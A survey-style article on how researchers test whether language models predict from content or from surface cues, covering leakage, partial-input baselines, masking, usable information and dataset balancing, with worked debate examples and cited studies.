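# Do language models predict from content or from surface cues? Masking tests and biases toward one answer

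## Surface cues, content and the basic tests

Language models are programs that learn statistical patterns from large bodies of text. People use them to predict outcomes from documents, such as which party wins a court case, whether a speaker is depressed, or whether a drug trial succeeded. A model that scores well on such a task may be using what the text says about the outcome, or something that merely tends to accompany it, such as a name or a stock phrase. Researchers distinguish these explanations mostly by changing the input and seeing how the predictions change.

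Suppose a model reads transcripts of formal debates and predicts whether the side for or against the motion won. The side for the motion wins 60% of the debates, and the model is right 70% of the time.

Different kinds of model could reach that figure. One might weigh the arguments. Another might go by the topic. If the side for the motion wins 80% of debates on half the topics and 40% on the other half, a model can answer "for" on the first half and "against" on the second, and be right 70% of the time without using the arguments. A model might also have learned the names of a few practised speakers who usually win. Someone might have edited the transcripts after the vote, so that a quarter of them contain a phrase such as "as the winner said" beside a speaker's name. A model that uses the phrase gets that quarter right, answers "for" on the rest, and scores 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 60% = 70%.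 Finally, a model with only a slight ability to spot the losers could answer "for" nearly every time.

### What accuracy hides

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is hard to interpret without the *majority baseline*, the accuracy reached by always giving the most frequent answer. In the debates, that baseline is 60%, so the model's 70% accuracy is ten points higher than what is possible without reading the transcripts.

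A *confusion matrix* shows how many times each combination of true and predicted outcome occurs. Each column below gives the four counts for one way of answering, across 100 debates in which the side for the motion won 60.

| | Always "for" | Leaning model | Balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For" won, model answered "for" | 60 | 58 | 45 |
| "For" won, model answered "against" | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| "Against" won, model answered "for" | 40 | 28 | 15 |
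| "Against" won, model answered "against" | 0 | 12 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| F1 for the class "for" | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| F1 for the class "against" | 0 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The F1 score of a class combines precision, the share of the model's answers for that class that are right, and recall, the share of the true cases that the model finds. The leaning model answers "against" 14 times and is right 12 times, a precision of 0.86, but it finds only 12 of the 40 debates that the side against the motion won, a recall of 0.30. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.86 × 0.30 / (0.86 + 0.30), or 0.44. *Macro-F1* averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight, however rare a class is, so it separates the leaning model from the balanced one when accuracy does not.

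A *class bias* is a tendency to predict one class more often than the evidence warrants. It affects macro-F1, but macro-F1 doesn't measure it. Signal detection theory uses two separate quantities, d′ for how well a model distinguishes two classes and c for how far it leans toward one. A good macro-F1 also doesn't show what the predictions are based on, so the balanced model in the table could be using only names.

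### Cue, content, shortcut, leakage

A *surface cue* is a feature of the input that correlates with the outcome but is not the evidence the task is about. In the debates, the topic, the speaker's name and the telltale phrase could all be surface cues. *Content* is what the text says that the task counts as bearing on the outcome, which in the debates means the claims, the evidence and the replies. A surface cue becomes a *shortcut* when a model uses it to predict.

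"As the winner said" is also *leakage*, text in the input that gives away the outcome and would not be available when making a real prediction. Leakage in a wider sense, covering eight types of error, is common in research that uses machine learning. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) surveyed the literature and found that reviewers had reported such errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. When they reran studies of civil war prediction, every paper that reported complex models beating logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, failed to reproduce because of leakage.

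Leakage should be excluded from any forecast. Whether to use the speaker's name depends on what the prediction is for, even when the transcript and the correlation are the same. A bookmaker predicting who will win next week has good reason to use a speaker's record. A judge marking the quality of the arguments should ignore it, because otherwise a newcomer with the better case would lose marks.

Researchers do not agree on where to draw the line between surface cues and content, and many never draw it explicitly. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to find out why a correlation was called spurious. Only 12 papers used a causal definition, which is the standard one in statistics. The most common reason, given in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not hold on new data. In 104 papers the reason was that it was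 irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it was harmful, and in 53 that a person would not use it. A correlation can be spurious by one of these criteria and not by another. For example, a debating champion's name may keep predicting victories on new data for years and still be irrelevant to whether the champion argued well.

The same word can count as content or as a surface cue, depending on the purpose. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give the example of "amazing" in a film review. They grant that the word is useful for sorting reviews into positive and negative, but consider it misleading in a test of whether a machine understands language, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. In such tests, they treat every correlation between a single simple feature and the label as spurious.

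Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, instead count sentiment words as content, because they correlate with the label by being what the task measures. Their experiment gives this some support. They rewrote reviews to remove the telltale words but keep the sentiment, and the predictions of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, shifted by less than one percentage point on average. So the model did not depend on those particular words. However, the experiment covered only one model and one training run, and it does not address the stricter requirement that Gardner and colleagues set for a test.

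Once the task has fixed the line, it can be put in symbols. In the notation of Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, a text X contains label-relevant content X_Y and a cue S, and Y is the outcome. The best predictor whose error does not depend on how cue and outcome happen to correlate is P(Y = 1 | X_Y), the probability of the outcome given the content alone. A model that has learned its training data perfectly, cue included, will depart from this. If cue and content are independent once the outcome is known, its log-odds are a plain sum:

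log-odds(model) = log-odds(content alone) + λ(s), where λ(s) = log [ P(S = s | Y = 1) / P(S = s | Y = 0) ].

Suppose a name appears in 30% of the debates that the side for the motion won and 10% of those it lost. Then λ is log 3, so the name multiplies the odds of "for" by three. If the arguments alone give "for" a 50% chance, the name raises it to 75%. In real debates the independence condition would often fail, because practised speakers also tend to argue better, and this overlap between name and argument makes the tests hard to interpret.

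### The tests

Five manipulations recur in the literature, and each has a simple version for the debates.

- A *partial-input test* gives the model only a part of the input that should not be enough, such as the motion and the speakers' names, and measures how well it still predicts.
- *Masking* replaces chosen words or passages with a placeholder and leaves the rest in place, so that every "Ms Okafor" becomes "SPEAKER 1".
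- Swapping the cue means exchanging the two speakers' names and leaving the speeches alone; a model that goes by the arguments should keep its answer.
- Reversing the content means keeping the names and rewriting the speeches so that the losing case becomes the stronger one; the answer should now flip.
- A *content-free input*, such as "N/A" where the transcript should be, reveals which answer the model gives by default.

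Swaps and reversals are both *counterfactual edits*, minimal rewrites that change one thing in the text and keep the rest.

### Sufficiency, reliance, recoverability

Researchers can answer three separate questions by removing or isolating a cue, and much confusion comes from mistaking the answer to one for the answer to another.

*Sufficiency* means that the cue alone is enough for good predictions. Suppose a model that sees only the speakers' names is right in 68% of debates, and a model that sees whole transcripts is right in 70%. The names are then sufficient, because they predict nearly as well as the transcripts. *Reliance* means that a given model's predictions get worse or change when the cue is removed. If the transcript model is tested again with the names masked, and it is still right 70% of the time and gives nearly all the same answers, it does not rely on the names even though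 they are sufficient. This can happen when practised speakers win by arguing well and the model has learned to recognise good arguments, so the names only repeat information it already gets from the speeches.

A second model with the same 70% might fall to 61% under the same masking, barely above the majority baseline. That model does rely on names. One can then retrain it from scratch on masked transcripts. If it climbs back to 69%, the case shows *recoverability*: a model retrained without the cue predicts about as well as before. The original model leaned on the names because they were there, and the transcripts held enough other signal to do without them. (Whether that other signal is content or a further cue that nobody thought to mask is a question the 69% leaves open.)

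In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) ran all three checks on real data. They predicted whether claims before the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers, ended in a win, a loss or something else. The inputs were short summaries drawn from judgments, which judges write after deciding the case. Their best interpretable model used 5,000 three-word phrases. A language model, DeepSeek, flagged 200 of these, including "claimant failed to", as likely to reveal the outcome.

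A classifier given only the 200 phrases flagged as giveaways reached a macro-F1 of 56.07 on a scale of 100. The model given all the phrases scored 62.27, and law students specialising in employment law, who read the same summaries, scored about 51. The giveaways were therefore nearly sufficient on their own, but the full model relied on them much less than that suggests. Its score fell only to 60.85 when the flagged phrases were removed at test time. When retrained without them, it scored 61.62, so it could predict almost as well from the remaining phrases. The main weakness of this test is the list of flagged phrases, because two legal reviewers agreed with DeepSeek's sorting of a sample of 30 phrases only 67% and 53% of the time. Some real giveaways probably stayed in the text. If so, the retrained model's score overstates how well it can predict without them.

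### Where the question came from

The modern form of these tests dates from 2018 and a task called natural language inference. A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The largest datasets came from paid online workers, who saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Since the task is about the relation between the two sentences, the hypothesis alone should not help a system choose the right answer.

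Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. On the Stanford dataset, SNLI, it was right 67.0% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would be right 34.3% of the time. On the two test sets of the more varied MultiNLI, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35%. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the labels in their wording. To contradict a caption quickly, they wrote "nobody" or "no", or described the people in it as asleep. To write something neutral, they added a purpose or a cause, which made neutral hypotheses longer.

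The same group then split the test data into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The strongest of three full systems scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The group concluded that such systems rely heavily on these traces. The gap supports that conclusion, but 72.7% is also more than twice the accuracy of guessing among three labels, so the system was using the premise in some way. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) later developed this objection in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. When they rewrote the premise to reverse the label, their model mostly changed its prediction to match.

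Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline on six, scoring 69.0% on SNLI. On the other four it matched the baseline exactly, because it gave every example the most frequent label. One of the six successes is hard to classify. On a dataset about the roles that nouns play in sentences, the model scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6% for systems given both sentences. Many of the dataset's hypotheses were sentences like "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise. Poliak and colleagues did not consider this strictly wrong, since the regularity holds in the world as well as in the dataset, but they thought it less interesting as inference.

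The term "shortcut learning" came two years later, from a paper mostly about images. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used it to group a range of known failures. Image classifiers that recognised cows on grass missed them on beaches. A system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common the disease was there. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, so a rule that passes the harder tests is not a shortcut by this definition. They wrote that which rule counts as the intended one is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". They also described an older parallel from animal psychology, in which rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze were smelling the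 paint and lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also score highly on inference datasets written by language models, so these datasets contain surface cues too. But a model may not use every regularity in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava took ten such regularities from MultiNLI and edited each one out to test whether two models used it. BERT used nine, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same family, used six. Neither model depended on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten.

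## What removing text can show in theory

A model can ignore a cue that is present in its data, as BERT and RoBERTa did with "always" and "never", so it matters whether a removal test examines the data or a particular trained model. The formal work applies most clearly to the data.

### Usable information

In Claude Shannon's information theory, a text is informative about an outcome to the extent that reading it reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which makes it a poor guide to what a real model can use. Encrypting all the debate transcripts would preserve their Shannon information about the winners, because an unlimited reader could decrypt them, but a text classifier could no longer use that information.

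Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited reader with a chosen family of models, V. The family might be every classifier that one can get by training BERT further on a task. They defined three quantities:

H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](Y) that any model f in V achieves

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any model f in V achieves

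I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that model f gives to the right outcome after reading the text X, and ∅ is a null input, such as an empty string. The negative logarithm measures surprise in bits. It is 1 bit if the model gave the right outcome a probability of 0.5, and 0 bits if it gave a probability of 1. *V-usable information*, I_V, is how much the text lowers the average surprise of the best model in the family.

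The family must meet one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. For any prediction a model in the family can make, the family must also contain a model that makes that prediction regardless of the input. Because the input can be ignored, usable information is never negative, and it is zero when text and outcome are independent. Unlike with Shannon information, processing the text can increase it. Decrypting a transcript creates usable information, and deleting distracting passages may too, so a shortened text can contain more usable information than the full text.

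Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned this into a score for single examples, pointwise V-information or PVI. They train one model, g′, on the texts and their labels, and another, g, on empty strings with the same labels. For an example x with the right label y that neither model trained on,

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).

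This is the gain in log-probability of the given label when the model sees the text. Its average over many examples estimates I_V. The score for a single example can be negative, which means that the text lowered the probability the model gave to the label. In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, "Cynthia chewed" is labelled "ungrammatical" and scores −3.5 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect the label is wrong.

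Suppose the two sides win equally often in a set of debates, so a model with a null input gives the right winner a probability of 0.5. For one debate, a model given only the speakers' names raises that probability to 0.8, and a model given the full transcript raises it to 0.9. The names supply log₂(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.68 bits, and the rest of the transcript adds log₂(0.9 / 0.8) = 0.17 bits. Accuracy would not distinguish these two models on this debate, because both pick the right winner. But a score in bits also depends on how well calibrated the model's probabilities are. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models for too long on SNLI, usable information fell sharply while accuracy hardly changed.

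The 0.17 bits are an example of *conditional* V-information, which subtracts what a cue B already supplies:

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X).

To estimate it, one trains a model on the cue alone and another on the cue and the text together. Scoring the cue and the remaining text separately and comparing the scores can mislead, as Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Conditional probing*. They studied whether a model's internal representation of a word records its part of speech. Most words have a usual part of speech, so the word itself is a strong baseline. A representation that recorded only the exceptions would score worse than the baseline and look useless, although it holds exactly the information the baseline lacks. Likewise, speeches that reveal only the upsets would look useless compared with the names of the usual winners.

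On SNLI, the full input gave BERT between 1.06 and 1.31 bits of usable information per example, depending on the label. The hypothesis alone gave between 0.55 and 0.59 bits, or about half. The premise alone gave almost nothing, but adding it to the hypothesis supplied the other half. Ethayarajh and colleagues also studied a set of online posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The posts held 0.72 bits of usable information, and 0.49 bits remained after the researchers deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words. Those words still supplied 0.48 bits to a model that already had the sentiment of the post, so they did more than indicate a negative tone.

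*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) uses these quantities to build a set of tests for datasets. One case is a collection of paired Reddit comments, where the task is to predict which comment readers preferred. The suspected cue is the difference in length, and the researchers removed it by repeating the shorter comment until it was as long as the other.

| What the model gets | What the figure measures | Bits |
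|---|---|---|
| Both comments | All usable information | 0.117 |
| Length difference only | What the cue supplies alone | 0.066 |
| Both comments, given the length difference | What the text adds to the cue | 0.069 |
| Comments made equally long | What remains without the cue | 0.031 |
| Original comments, given the equalised ones | What the cue adds to the rest | 0.073 |

A cue is sufficient in the strictest sense if the text adds nothing to it. Recoverability means that the cue adds nothing to the rest, so a model trained without it would do as well. Length meets neither condition here, because length and the rest of the text each add information to the other. The figures are rough. The information in the equalised comments plus what the cue adds to them comes to 0.104 bits, whereas perfect estimates would give at least the 0.117 bits in the original comments. This shortfall of 0.013 bits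 is larger than the 0.01 bits that Zhang and colleagues use as their threshold for counting a cue as informative. Xu and colleagues proved that such errors shrink as the dataset grows and are harder to control for complex model families.

Every figure in the table comes from models trained afresh on a particular version of the input, so it shows what models of that kind can get out of the data. It doesn't measure what an existing model relies on when given the full text. The approach is still in use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the common scale of bits as the approach's main strength, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the conditional version to models' internal representations.

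### Why a failed partial-input test does not clear a dataset

A high score on a partial-input test means that the dataset contains a usable cue, but a low score may not prove that the dataset is clean. The SNLI premises suggest this, since they contributed nothing alone but about half of the total when combined with the hypotheses.

To illustrate the problem, suppose that faulty transcription software leaves a stray symbol, * or #, in each half of every debate transcript, and that the side for the motion wins exactly when the two symbols differ.

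| Symbol in first half | Symbol in second half | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| * | * | Against |
| * | # | For |
| # | * | For |
| # | # | Against |

This rule is the *exclusive-or* of the two symbols. If the four rows are equally common, a model that sees only one half is right 50% of the time, because each symbol appears equally often with each winner. A model that sees both halves can be right 100% of the time without reading an argument. Each half provides 0 bits of information about the winner on its own and 1 bit when the other half is known. Partial-input tests run on each half separately would therefore miss a cue that decides every case.

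Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of this into SNLI. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Each code word appeared with all three labels, so it did not reveal the label by itself, but each pair of code words appeared with only one label.

The researchers then looked for patterns of this kind that nobody had planted. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis was right on 70.1% of SNLI examples. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised accuracy to 74.6%. This gain equals 15% of the "hard" examples, those that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one hard example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". The hypothesis-only model answered "entailment", but the model given "camera" correctly answered "contradiction". The most similar training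 examples were captions of children smiling at cameras.

Feng and colleagues count this as a cue rather than content because the extra noun looks useless to a person. That is debatable, since people do tend to smile at cameras, and a noun from the premise is part of the evidence the task is about. The full model also scored 88.3%, so the extra noun leaves most of its lead over the hypothesis-only model unexplained. The result does show that a real dataset can contain simple patterns that no hypothesis-only test would find.

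A partial-input test that finds nothing therefore rules out only patterns in the part of the input it covers, and only those that the chosen kind of model can detect. Gururangan and colleagues' simpler classifier scored three points lower than BERT on the SNLI hypotheses. SWAG, a test of everyday reasoning, shows the same risk on a larger scale. Its makers filtered out examples that a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers could solve, but BERT, given the full input, soon did well on the rest. Feng and colleagues took this to suggest that cues may have survived the filtering, though BERT might also have been better at the task. Even when a dataset contains such patterns, models may not rely on them, and there is evidence that models use the full input on SNLI-style data.

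### Which correlations are spurious

Like "camera", a word such as "amazing" in a film review is a debatable case, and researchers have tried to find a general rule. Gardner and colleagues apply the strictest one to tests of language understanding, counting every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. They call a task without such correlations a *competency problem*. With two labels, this means that P(label | word) = 0.5 for every word.

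Gardner and colleagues' argument has two premises. One is that meaning depends on how words combine, as with a sarcastic "amazing". The other is that people who make datasets can be biased. The argument models a biased author as someone who draws examples from an unbiased pool. Whenever a certain word comes with the label that seems wrong for it, the author discards the example with probability r and draws again. Among the examples that contain the word, the favoured label then has a share of 1 / (2 − r). If authors discard half of the examples that seem wrong, the share is two thirds instead of a half. The share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data in the same way does not reduce the bias.

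This leads to a statistical test for single words. If a word occurs n times and a share p of those occurrences have a certain label, then

z = (p − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n ),

where p₀ is the share that the label would have without bias, one third for SNLI. Take a word that has the label "neutral" in 40% of its occurrences. If it occurs 90 times, z is 1.3, which could easily be chance. If it occurs 9,000 times, z is 13. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, so they set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, equivalent to a z of about 5.

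Earlier searches for cues looked for words that almost always appear with one label, such as "nobody". The z-test also detects common words that lean only slightly toward a label, and it flagged many more words in SNLI. "For" and "to" had the highest scores for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment. To test whether models had learned these associations, Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI only a single word as input. The model assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when given the 50 words with the highest z for that label than when given the 50 with the lowest. They admit that such inputs are very unnatural, so the experiment may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

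The test is a sound way to detect correlations, but the correlations it detects are not necessarily all spurious. Eisenstein (2022) examined this in *Informativeness and Invariance*, using a toy language in which every sentence has a subject, a verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious", and the label is the sentiment. A word is informative if it correlates with the label. Separately, the label is invariant to a word if changing only that word leaves the label unchanged.

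Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 75% of sentences about pizza are positive and 75% of those about sushi are negative. The word "pizza" then helps predict sentiment. But changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the sentiment the same, so the word is correlated with sentiment without having a causal effect on it. A model that relies on this correlation will make mistakes when reviewers have different tastes.

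Conversely, a word can be uninformative on its own and still affect the label. Suppose that half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation. "Delicious" and "wasn't" then each occur equally often in praise ("was delicious") and complaint ("wasn't delicious"), so both words pass Gardner and colleagues' test. Yet changing "was" to "wasn't" reverses the sentiment every time. This is the exclusive-or again, and here it is clearly legitimate content.

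Real writers use negation less than half the time. If 10% of positive and 10% of negative sentences contain a negation, 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive, even when the data is collected without bias. For every word to be uninformative, several balances have to hold exactly at once, and more complex language requires more of them. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word will correlate with the label in almost any real dataset, and that only knowledge of the subject can identify which correlations threaten a model's reliability.

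One can also question some premises of Eisenstein's argument. It assumes that the text causes the label, but a reviewer who already dislikes a film chooses words to fit that opinion. It also requires a causal model, which is easy to write for a toy language but, as Eisenstein accepts, probably impossible to write for a real one. Partial knowledge is often enough, however. Most people would agree that replacing one actor's name with another's should not change the sentiment of a film review. Gardner and colleagues' condition is still a reasonable design goal for a test of language understanding, which aims to make single words useless for predicting the label. It does not work as a definition of what is spurious, because it treats "pizza" and "delicious" alike.

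It may be impossible to balance a dataset fully without also removing what a model should learn from it. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any word can mislead in some context and argue that the same is true of any combination of words. They give a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the individual words are balanced. A model could still memorise the pairs instead of learning what "not" does, and would then take "not very good" for praise because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words as well, but each phrase in this dataset is a single pair, so nothing would be left to learn. In general, if a dataset is balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest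 text, nothing in the texts predicts the label.

Balancing therefore fails at both extremes, but Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of it would remove the cues and keep the signal. They also grant that partial balancing can make models generalise better. Gardner and colleagues found some evidence for this in a subset of SNLI that an earlier project had selected because its examples were ambiguous to models. The subset had proved better for training than the full set, and it contained far fewer flagged words than a random subset of the same size.

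Editing examples can also weaken correlations between single words and labels, if the edits reverse the label about half the time. Gardner and colleagues derived this rule under strong independence assumptions and compared it with two sets of edited data. In a set of yes/no questions, the median word had a 43% chance of coming with a reversed label, and almost all correlations with single words disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the correlations were as strong as before.

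Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that perfect balancing would be undesirable even if it were possible. People rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a model trained on fully balanced data could not learn these assumptions. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they would like models not to learn. So they too end up judging correlations by what the prediction is for, as with the bookmaker and the judge.

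### Masked text is unfamiliar text

Even when researchers have settled which words are surface cues, a fall in a model's accuracy after masking them can have more than one cause. The model may have been using those words as evidence. It may also have made errors because the masked text was unfamiliar, for example if it had never seen a transcript with "SPEAKER 1" in place of every name. This difference between a model's training inputs and its test inputs is called a *distribution shift*.

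The best-known statement of the problem comes from research on images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) evaluated methods that identify which parts of an image matter to a classifier. The usual check was to delete those parts and see how far accuracy fell. When they replaced a random 90% of each image with a uniform value, a standard classifier's accuracy dropped from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new models trained on the degraded images reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, so most of the original drop had some other cause. Their remedy, *remove and retrain*, is to delete the same parts from the training data and train a new model before measuring accuracy.

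O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, found the same with text. They trained models to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles and altered the more distant part of the preceding text. A model trained with only the nouns left in that part lost just 20% of the usable information that the distant text had provided for the next 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Training with all the content words kept and the rest deleted even improved predictions beyond those tokens. But when they made such deletions only at test time, in a model trained on ordinary text, its predictions became much worse. Shuffling words within groups of three did fairly little harm in both set-ups, so the size of the problem depends on the kind of removal.

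Retraining solves the problem by changing the question from whether the original model relied on the removed text to whether a retrained model can recover the answer without it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one they set out to explain. They also point out that when two features carry the same information, deleting one makes no difference after retraining.

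One of their demonstrations probably mistakes a model's reliance on features for an artefact of deleting them. They generated data with 16 features, of which four carried information about the label, and deleted the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining but didn't fall when they retrained the model, which they took as proof that the test without retraining was misleading. But all 16 features shared a strong source of noise, and a model can use the 12 to cancel that noise out of the other four, so the original model probably did depend on the features they deleted.

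Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make a related reply to Hooker and colleagues. They argue that for a single trained model, replacing part of the input clearly caused the drop, but the change in prediction is hard to interpret. Suppose a BERT model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask symbol, which never occurred in that training. The model's prediction can't reflect anything it learned about sentiment from the data, and will depend largely on accidents such as its random initial weights. People who read that a word was "important" to a prediction don't expect that finding to depend on such accidents.

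Their remedy is to make masked text familiar. During training, they add a second copy of every example, with the same label but with most of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. It also changed the results of removal tests. On a set of yes/no questions, deleting the words that a random search picked out as most important reduced ordinary models' confidence in their answers by 56 points, but only by 32 points in models trained with masking. Much of the words' apparent importance had come from the models' unfamiliarity with gaps. The method lets researchers test a single model without retraining it for every cue, but they must be able to train that model, so it doesn't help with a finished model that they can only query.

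For such models, the choice of placeholder matters. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing the same words from the input of ordinary models. Accuracy held up best when they used BERT's mask symbol or blocked the model's attention to the words. Replacing the words' numerical representations with zeros gave accuracy up to 10 points lower than using the mask symbol. Even standard masks can disrupt models when texts are short. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) reports that when just two important words were masked in sentences from film reviews, BERT-type models formed internal representations far from any they had formed on their training data.

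A placeholder can also lower a model's performance when no text is missing. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) describes experiments on LLaDA, a language model that writes by filling in masked positions. Adding extra masks to its input lowered performance by up to 27 percentage points, while adding dots instead lowered it by at most 10. In Dream, another model of this type, masks and dots had similar effects. A masking test is therefore worth repeating with a different placeholder.

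Another easy check is to count nonsensical answers. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) switched off parts of several models to see whether they would answer from memory or from the material they were given, and counted the answers that fitted neither source. These were fairly rare, and in the one model where they became more common, leaving them out did not alter the trend. This rules out a general breakdown in those models, but the check doesn't help when a model must choose between "for" and "against", because it will give a valid-looking answer however confused it is.

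Hooker and colleagues used random deletion as a baseline, which suggests a more direct control. In the earlier example, a model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61% when researchers masked the speakers' names. They could mask the same number of randomly chosen words instead. If accuracy then fell to 62%, the gaps could explain nearly all of the drop, and if it stayed at 70%, the names themselves would be the more likely explanation. The comparison is imperfect because random words include some of the argument and names occur in particular places in a sentence. A name can also carry real information about the outcome, in which case a drop in accuracy would be evidence that the model relies on names, but not that it uses them as a shortcut.

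## Experiments that show the model only part of the input

A partial-input test removes much more of the input than masking a speaker's name does, sometimes including what the task is about. Researchers have shown models only the interviewer's words from clinical interviews, and have asked language models to answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time. An option is right or wrong only as an answer to a question, so a model that can't see the question might be expected to do no better.

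People who see only the four answer options can often do better than the 25% expected from random guessing. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium from a school science test, many would choose trees, because the question was probably about renewable resources. An options-only score above 25% can therefore come from a badly written test, knowledge of the subject, or memory of the test itself.

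The hypothesis-only tests of 2018 trained a classifier on many thousands of incomplete examples, so it could learn whatever patterns the dataset held. The newer experiments mostly prompt an already trained model with a few examples or none. A high score shows what the model can already do with the options, but a low score is weaker evidence that the dataset is clean than it was in the 2018 tests, because the model had little chance to learn the dataset's patterns.

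### Choosing an answer without the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options from three benchmarks. ARC holds school science questions, MMLU covers 57 subjects, and HellaSwag asks which ending best fits a described situation. Accuracy was significantly above the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest margin was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it chose the right ending 58.5% of the time. People wrote HellaSwag's right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may be enough to tell them apart.

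Balepur and colleagues tested three possible explanations, one of which was that the models had memorised the answers. They gave the models each question with four blank options, or with the right answer printed four times, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could succeed. The models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin. This makes it unlikely that they had memorised the letters, but a model that remembered an answer's wording but not its letter would also fail this test.

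Models might also favour or distrust certain options regardless of the alternatives, such as any statement containing "not". To test this, the researchers showed each option alone and asked whether it was right. They converted the replies into a score comparable with ordinary accuracy. A model that accepted k options, including the right one, scored 1/k. It scored 0 if it accepted only wrong options and 0.25 if it accepted none. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than options-only accuracy, so the models gained something from comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two models did better with single options than with all four. Simple preferences may help little in other subjects. In *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), a rule that always picked the option most often right in the training data scored 28.1%, against 25.0% for chance.

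The remaining possibility was that the models inferred the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues asked each model to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as answering from the options directly, and substituting an unrelated question lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases. In 42% of the 43 ARC items for which LLaMA-2 wrote an answerable question and picked the right option, its question meant the same as the original. But the two methods agreed only moderately on which items they got right, so guessing the question can't explain all of the models' success.

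Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test on twelve newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They used 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA, and ran every model with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. All the models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

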